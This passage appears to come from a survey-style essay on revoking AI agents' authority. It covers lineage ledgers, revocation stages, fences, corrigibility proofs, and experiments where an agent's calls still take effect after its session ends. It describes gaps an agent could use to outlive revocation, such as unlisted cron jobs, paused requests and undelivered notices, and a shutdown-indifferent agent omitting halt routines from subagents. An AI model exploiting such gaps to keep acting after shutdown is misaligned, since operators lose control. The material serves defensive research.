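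Retiring an agent and revoking it affect its descendants differently. If an improved version replaces A, the agents below A keep running. If P revokes A, the ledger adds A's mark to a permanent list, and the checkpoint before each protected action searches a generation's ancestry for that mark. Restoring a backup doesn't avoid this. Without a new, independent grant, a restored version can enter only as the successor of a generation that is still authorised, and a revoked line has none left.

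Zhu and Wang compared this scheme with simpler rules on 32 cases they designed, 14 that a system should allow and 18 that it should refuse. Their scheme got all 32 right. A rule that revokes everything below a withdrawn link got 23 right, failing on some cases of copying, replacement and rollback. A rule that checks each new version separately against its parent's limits got 29 right. The simpler rules were the researchers' own stripped-down versions of what other systems do, so the scores don't rank real products.

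They also killed the ledger program at 16 points during a replacement. After each restart, exactly one generation was active, either the old or the new. Their prototype doesn't verify who is sending it commands, which a real deployment would have to do. The guarantee also covers only actions that pass through the checkpoint.

Each generation has exactly one parent, so C in the five-party example doesn't fit because it has two managers, A and B. If A started C and P revokes A, C stops too, even though B still needs it. P could avoid this by running two copies of C, one under each manager. VERA, by contrast, handles several parents but has no rule for copies, budgets or backups.

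### Agents that accept shutdown

All these designs work whether or not the agent cooperates, while an older line of research tries to build agents that would cooperate. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, including by switching it off. Such an agent must also preserve its creators' ability to make corrections as it creates other agents, so it should build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.

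They tried to write a goal that would produce this behaviour. Their agent maximises a utility function, a number that scores outcomes. U_N scores its normal work and U_S rewards a proper shutdown. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent's score is U_N. If somebody does, its score is U_S + f, where

f = E[U_N, if nobody presses] − E[U_S, if somebody presses]

E is the expected value, given what the agent has done so far. The correction f makes the two outcomes equally good on average, so the agent gains nothing by changing how likely the button is to be pressed.

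The correction also removes any reason to care whether subagents can be stopped. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could include a routine that brings the machines to a safe halt, at a small cost in time. With invented numbers:

| | No halt routine | Halt routine |
|---|---|---|
| Value of normal work (U_N) | 100 | 99 |
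| Value of the shutdown (U_S) | 0 | 50 |
| Correction (f) | 100 | 49 |
| Score if somebody presses the button | 100 | 99 |

The agent leaves the routine out because doing so scores it one more point whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however bad the failed shutdown. A variant by Armstrong, one of those colleagues, avoids this fault, but its agent acts as if it held false beliefs and takes bad gambles. It is also unclear how much an agent should give up to protect its shutdown behaviour. An agent that set no limit might spend all its effort checking and rechecking that behaviour.

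Ten years later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) still lists inheritance by subagents among the things that indifference methods of this kind fail to ensure. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a goal that penalises an agent for creating agents that won't accept updates, and applies the same requirement to whatever those agents create. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such agents. For the near term, the paper suggests listing actions that train a neural network on the wrong kind of goal. That list would miss the most common delegation by today's agents, such as starting a subagent with a tool call or adding a line to a cron schedule, because these actions don't train a network.

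Some later versions of the problem leave subagents out. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Thornley's formulation as requiring an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Whether these conditions cover subagents depends on what counts as shutting down, which they don't settle. If A stops but C keeps working on A's orders, it seems odd to say that A has shut down.

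### Willing agents and outside checks

Soares and colleagues think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an agent cleverer than its designers may find a way round any barrier. Zhu and Wang instead treat every generation as hostile and require only that each protected action pass through a checkpoint the agent can't change.

Much depends on whether the designers can list every route by which an agent can act. They probably can if the agent's only power is to request payments through one bank, but they may well miss a route if it has a command line and a network connection. Nobody had planned for the message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026, for example. A cooperative agent would be most useful when the designers might have missed a route, because it could report the jobs it had scheduled elsewhere and cancel them.

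However, cooperation is much harder to verify than a checkpoint, and Soares and colleagues concluded that they had no working design for a cooperative agent. Their argument concerns agents able to outwit their designers, and they say that simpler ones are easy to program to stop. Good intentions aren't enough for simpler agents either, since the models that Choi and colleagues tested had no reason to resist a revocation and still misjudged who had kept their authority. An agent's good intentions also don't stop a thief from using a stolen token.

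It makes sense to let the checkpoint decide what an agent is authorized to do, and to ask for the agent's help with what the checkpoint can't control. The checkpoint can encourage that help by refusing every subagent that isn't in the ledger, because an agent then has to register its subagents before they can be useful.

A shared agent can also stop too readily. Suppose P tells A to shut down, and A passes the command on to C, which also works for B. If C obeys at once, B loses C's help too. A gate like SoundGate could instead refuse only the actions C takes for A.

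## Checking that a revocation is complete

Suppose P has told A to stop, cancelled its tokens and killed its processes. Before giving the work to another agent, he wants to know whether anything can still happen under A's old authority. A success message is rarely enough to tell him, because it usually confirms something narrower, as with the success codes of OAuth servers and the Linux kernel.

If everything runs inside one program on one machine, a test can check directly whether work has stopped. Joshi's tests press Stop, then check that no new tool call or model request has started and that no child process is still alive. They count requests by sequence number because timestamps can put two close events in the wrong order. Lu proposes having an independent verifier check that all the related work has stopped.

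Nobody can inspect every gateway, queue and outside service when they belong to several organisations, so P has to rely on records. Two proposals from 2026 set out which records would be enough.

### Six stages from decision to effect

Liu and colleagues, in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, follow a single withdrawn grant through six stages, C0 to C5. The last column gives a hypothetical example in which the building firm writes to a timber merchant with several branches.

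| Stage | What has happened | In the building firm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The owner signs a letter withdrawing the site manager's authority |
| C1 | The notice is in the outgoing queue | The letter is in the post |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it | The merchant's head office signs for it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it | Head office files it |
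| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block and returned a receipt | Every branch confirms that it has closed her account |
| C5 | No effect has got through at any gateway during a chosen period | No timber has left any branch on her order that week |

A revocation is complete if C0 holds, every gateway has reached C4, and C5 holds at every gateway for the chosen period. Stages C1 to C3 only show how far the notice has travelled. The evidence for C5 must come from the place where the effect would occur, so the owner would count the timber in the yards rather than ask the branches whether they had released any.

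Liu and colleagues prove that records from the first four stages can't show whether a revocation is complete. Two runs can have identical records up to C3 but different outcomes. In one, every gateway installs the block and refuses all later calls. In the other, the link to one gateway fails, and a call gets through there. A test that reads only those records must give the same result for both runs, so it either wrongly reports the second revocation as complete or can never confirm the first. The solution is to collect evidence from C4 and C5, or to build gateways that refuse calls when they have received no recent messages, as they do with heartbeat credentials.

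### The experiment

The second run comes from the researchers' experiment with the blocked relay link. The experiment used 16 machines, including eight gateways and two relays. The other six ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server), its database, the two services where effects would appear, a program that made the calls and a program that caused the fault.

Each block of the experiment had three phases: normal delivery, a fault and a recovery. In every phase Keycloak ended a session and sent a signed notice to both relays, and the driver program then made 225 calls.

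With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 6,750 calls in 30 blocks. During the fault, the four gateways behind the blocked link admitted all 112 of their calls in every block, and each call created a file or a database row. The gateways therefore enforce the revocation when it reaches them, and the calls take effect when admitted, so the blocked link explains the difference.

The 112 of 225 calls that went through reflect how many gateways were behind the faulty link, not how often such links fail. The researchers had spread the calls evenly over the gateways before the first run, so the four behind the faulty link got 28 each. If the link had served only one gateway, 28 calls would have gone through.

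An acknowledgement can also prevent a repair. Keycloak can push a notice to a relay or hold it until the relay requests it. In a test of the second method, the gateway admitted calls until its relay requested the notice, then refused all 225 calls. But a relay can't recover a notice this way once it has acknowledged it, because Keycloak has marked the notice as delivered. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a notice pending until the gateways' receipts arrive.

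### An agent that can change its plans

The 225 calls were a fixed list, but a real agent might react to a refusal by trying something else. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an existing test agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, on ten tasks with files and databases. They let the agent finish its first tool call, ended its session before it saw the result, and waited until both relays had confirmed the notice. The agent then continued, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last one.

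| | Block reached the gateways | Notice stopped at the relay |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all admitted |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

Agents whose calls still worked made about eleven times as many calls as agents whose calls were refused. An agent that meets refusals has less reason to continue, so this doesn't mean that a failed delivery makes an agent more active. Many of the admitted calls changed nothing, and four of the 20 runs had no effects. The agent was also weak, succeeding in only 4 of 60 runs, even though nobody revoked anything in 20 of the 60. Still, the test shows that an agent can keep changing files and databases after both relays have stored the notice.

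### Deciding when to say "complete"

Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitor that collects the evidence and gives one of four verdicts. Before the monitor starts, the operator fixes the list of gateways, the calls to watch and the length of the period.

| Verdict | When the monitor gives it |
|---|---|
| Complete within the stated limits | Every gateway has sent a receipt, the period has ended, and all the expected calls failed without effect |
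| Partial | Some gateways haven't confirmed the block |
| Indeterminate | The gateways have confirmed it, but evidence about effects is missing |
| Violated | A gateway admitted a call, or an effect occurred |

A violation stays on the record even if the missing receipt arrives later. Otherwise, the late receipt would make a failed revocation appear successful, and nobody would look for the damage.

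The researchers compared the monitor with two simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. The rule that accepted storage by the relay (C3) as completion was wrong in the other seven, and the rule that required every gateway's receipt (C4) was wrong in five. The monitor got all eight right, but the researchers wrote the cases and designed the monitor to distinguish them, so this is a check of the software and not an independent trial.

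The first verdict has important limits. A gateway missing from the operator's list could still be admitting calls, and a call made after the period ends could still succeed. The list of calls is easy to draw up in an experiment, but an operator can't predict what a hostile agent will try. A week without calls may only mean that the agent is waiting. The contract covers only one grant at a time. If P's decision should also apply to C and D, someone first has to work out which of their grants to withdraw, as VERA does, and then check each one.

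### Work that has already passed the check

A receipt from every gateway shows that new calls will fail, but a call that has already passed its permission check may still take effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, looked for such calls in widely used software by pausing work after the check, withdrawing the permission, waiting for the system to confirm the change and then letting the work continue.

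Kafka stores streams of messages on a group of servers. Santos-Grueiro paused a request to write a message, deleted the permission, and waited until every server in the group had applied the deletion. When the request resumed, it still wrote its message. In Kubernetes, a new request to create an object failed after the deletion, but a request paused beforehand succeeded in all 30 trials. NATS, a messaging system, was more misleading. After an operator cleared its queue, all the relevant counters were at zero, but a program that had already received a message still published the result in all 30 trials.

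Each of these systems did what its documentation promised, but the promise did not extend as far as the effect. Santos-Grueiro calls the last moment at which anyone can still prevent an effect its "effect frontier", and argues that a claim of completion holds only for the path it covers. Santos-Grueiro's own first model of Kafka covered too little of the path. It ended when all the servers had applied the deletion, so it missed the paused request.

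One repair is to check the permission again just before the request takes effect. In Kubernetes, this second check stopped all 30 paused requests, although a small gap remained between the check and the saving of the object. The other repair is a fence, which blocks old authority at the point of use. In Santos-Grueiro's version for Kafka, each request records which version of the permission it used and holds a lease until its message is written. To revoke the permission, the fence refuses new leases under that version, waits for the existing ones to end, and only then reports success.

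Unrelated requests continued while the fence waited. The full version of the fence cut throughput by a median of 19% with 32 concurrent senders and 15% with 128. These figures come from 12 runs on one test system, and the fence covers only one kind of write with a fixed group of servers. A request that hangs would also delay the report of success, though nobody could start new work under the old permission during the delay.

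Expiry has the same gap. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives the example of a lease that ends at time 10. At time 9, an agent starts a call that nobody can cancel. The call completes at time 11, so its effect comes after the lease has ended.

### One withdrawn authority across many services

With a fence at one service, P still has to check several services and the messages passing between them. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* defines a state called root-scoped authorization quiescence. A root is where a chain of authority starts. It is quiescent when nothing can produce a new effect under its withdrawn authority and every effect already accepted under that authority is on record, even if other work continues.

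In the five-party example, P's grants to A and B can be separate roots. Suppose C, while working for A, reserved timber with a merchant and queued a message confirming the reservation, as in Zhu and Wang's example of an effect that survives cancellation, token revocation and process exit. Killing C as well would not recall the message, and C could no longer work for B.

The protocol handles both problems in five steps:

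1. The cut. A central ledger retires the current version of A's grant, which has a number, and moves on to the next number. In the same step it fixes the list of services and channels to check and the list of messages already sent under the old version. From then on, nobody can issue or pass on authority under it.
2. The fences. Each service installs its own fence, which rejects any action that relies on the old version.
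3. The messages in transit. The ledger matches every message on the list with exactly one outcome.
4. The shared work. Tasks that A's grant supported must end, or move to a grant that doesn't depend on it.
5. The verdict. Each service signs a statement of what it found, and a separate verifier combines the statements.

The cut stops new orders at a merchant only once the merchant installs its fence. If P makes the cut at 9:00 and the merchant installs its fence at 9:04, an order the merchant accepts at 9:02 stands. Once the fence is up, the merchant must issue a receipt naming that order and the authority behind it. An order that reaches the merchant at 9:05 fails. Whether an order came before the fence depends only on the merchant's own log, so nobody has to compare clocks at different companies.

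The verifier has to account for messages because every service can correctly report that it has no work left while a message is in transit between two of them. After the merchant sends a message to the depot, for example, the merchant's outgoing queue and the depot's incoming queue may both be empty until the message arrives. Each message therefore has a unique identifier, a record of its sending, and one of three outcomes: the receiver accepted it into a named task, a fence rejected it, or it expired under a deadline that the service enforces. Comparing totals would not be enough, because a lost message and a duplicated one would cancel out. If the depot accepts the message, the verifier then checks the task that the message started.

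### Moving shared work to another grant

C may continue for B only through an explicit switch from A's grant to B's. The ledger records which grant C is using for each task and which others would be sufficient. The switch happens in one indivisible step, after a new permission check against the current version of B's grant. It can't change the remaining work or widen its effects. If B only let C enter the yard, C can't use the switch to complete A's order for timber.

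D doesn't move automatically when C does. D's task has to be switched separately or included in the same ledger step as C's. If P had required both A and B to approve the job, B's grant alone would not be enough, and the work would have to stop.

The switch lets an auditor check whether C's support is independent. In VERA, C keeps its authority because a path through B exists, but here C must also have stopped using the path through A.

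### Three verdicts

The verifier has three possible answers. With A's grant withdrawn, it would judge these situations as follows:

| What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every fence is in place, every message has an outcome, and C's tasks have ended or moved to B's grant | Quiescent |
| C's reservation under A's grant is still open | Not quiescent |
| The records are complete, but the message to the depot has no outcome | Not quiescent |
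| The merchant won't say whether it can still confirm the reservation | Indeterminate |
| The merchant can't prove that it installed a fence | Indeterminate |

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence, so the verdict is "not quiescent" if the reservation is open and another service is silent. P's next step depends on the verdict. In the second and third rows he has something to close, while in the last two he has to get information or cut the service off. Waiting longer never changes either verdict to "quiescent".

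Zhu and Wang prove that a verifier must return the third verdict when a service reveals nothing. Suppose the merchant offers no way to ask about pending work, no fence, no enforced expiry and no receipts. It may have nothing left to do for A, or it may hold a delayed job that will buy timber on Thursday. A verifier that answers "quiescent" is wrong in the second case, and one that never gives that answer can't confirm the first. More computing power or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because P's records are the same in both cases. The argument has the same form as Liu and colleagues' proof about the first four stages, except that here the missing information is at the service itself.

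P can therefore lose the chance of a positive verdict as soon as A first uses such a merchant, long before P considers revoking anything. A service that goes offline permanently has the same effect. The protocol prioritizes safety over availability, so an operator may wait indefinitely for a certificate even though nothing is wrong.

### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang ran 17 cases with a ledger on one machine and a separate worker process, including the runs with late effects, in which only a fence stopped the scheduled work. In other cases, they restarted the ledger, or had a process that had opened the ledger before the revocation try to act on what it had read then. The fence still worked in both. In the case with shared work, the task moved to the current version of the second grant and continued.

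All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A second program, which shared no code with the first, reached the same results from the records. The researchers then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by moving the sending of a message to after the cut, and recalculated the hashes so that the files looked intact. The second program rejected all 44.

These tests show that the software follows the design, but they involved no outside providers, and the same two people wrote the design, the cases and both programs. The proof that a "quiescent" verdict is never false also depends on nine assumptions. The most demanding is that the list of services and channels is complete. If an agent has added a line to a cron schedule that no listed service covers, the verifier can issue a false certificate. Liu and colleagues' monitor has the same weakness with an unlisted gateway, though it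 might still catch the effect if somebody is watching the place where it occurs.

The two proposals also differ on late effects. Liu and colleagues count any effect during the chosen period as a violation. Zhu and Wang allow an effect after the cut if the service accepted the action before its own fence was in place, and they ask for a receipt. The strict rule suits an operator measuring how well a revocation worked, while the receipts are more useful to one who has to clean up afterwards, because together they list what A's authority set in motion while the fences were being put in place.

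### Effects that have already happened

Neither proposal can undo effects that have already occurred. Zhu and Wang say their certificate doesn't mean that anyone has reversed earlier actions, finished the job or stopped every process. Lu likewise says that shutdown reaches only activity still under the operator's control. Stopping an agent doesn't undo changes it has made to another organisation's system or retrieve information it has sent outside.

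P may still be able to compensate for an effect by doing something that offsets it, such as cancelling an order and asking for a refund. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, traces this approach in agent software to the Saga pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. In a Saga, each step of a long job has a compensating step, and if the job fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a message that corrects a mistaken notification, and contrasts it with deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement, which no later step can undo. Before a rollback begins, its software shows the user which steps it can't reverse.

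Compensation, or undoing the effects of an earlier action, also needs authority. If P has withdrawn all of A's rights at the merchant, A can't cancel the order it placed by mistake, so P needs someone else with the right to cancel it. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate job that needs its own permission.

Restoring the exact earlier state is harder still. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person restoring it must already have the right to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Once outsiders have read a private document that was published, the third condition can't be met, even if the document is deleted.

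Two researchers sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4, which includes sending information to outsiders and is the default for unknown calls. They put 115 tools, about a fifth, in R4. The ratings are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with an AI's help, he kept only 75 unchanged and raised 67, so the R4 count could well be too low.

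Their tests also show that restoring an earlier state can harm people who had nothing to do with the revocation. If A edits a file and B then adds a paragraph, putting back the copy from before A's edit deletes B's paragraph. In their tests with files, restoring the saved copy always lost such later work. Merging the two sets of changes kept it when the edits were in different paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to sort out. In a database, dropping a table that an agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent started, but also deleted a row that somebody had added since. System R could restore its records of grants as if one grant had never existed, because the records showed everything that depended on it, but a file has no record of which later changes relied on A's.

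P can instead build in a delay before effects that nobody can reverse. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an agent that trades through a blockchain, a shared ledger that grows in numbered blocks. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, and each trade must wait 64 blocks and then pass a permission check. Suppose the agent submits a $50,000 trade and its owner revokes its authority five blocks later. The revocation becomes final about 25 blocks after the trade was submitted, so the check at 64 blocks stops the trade. If she revokes it after 50 blocks instead, the revocation becomes final at about 70 blocks, and the trade may go through first. The delay must be longer than the slowest revocation, and every legitimate trade has to wait just as long.
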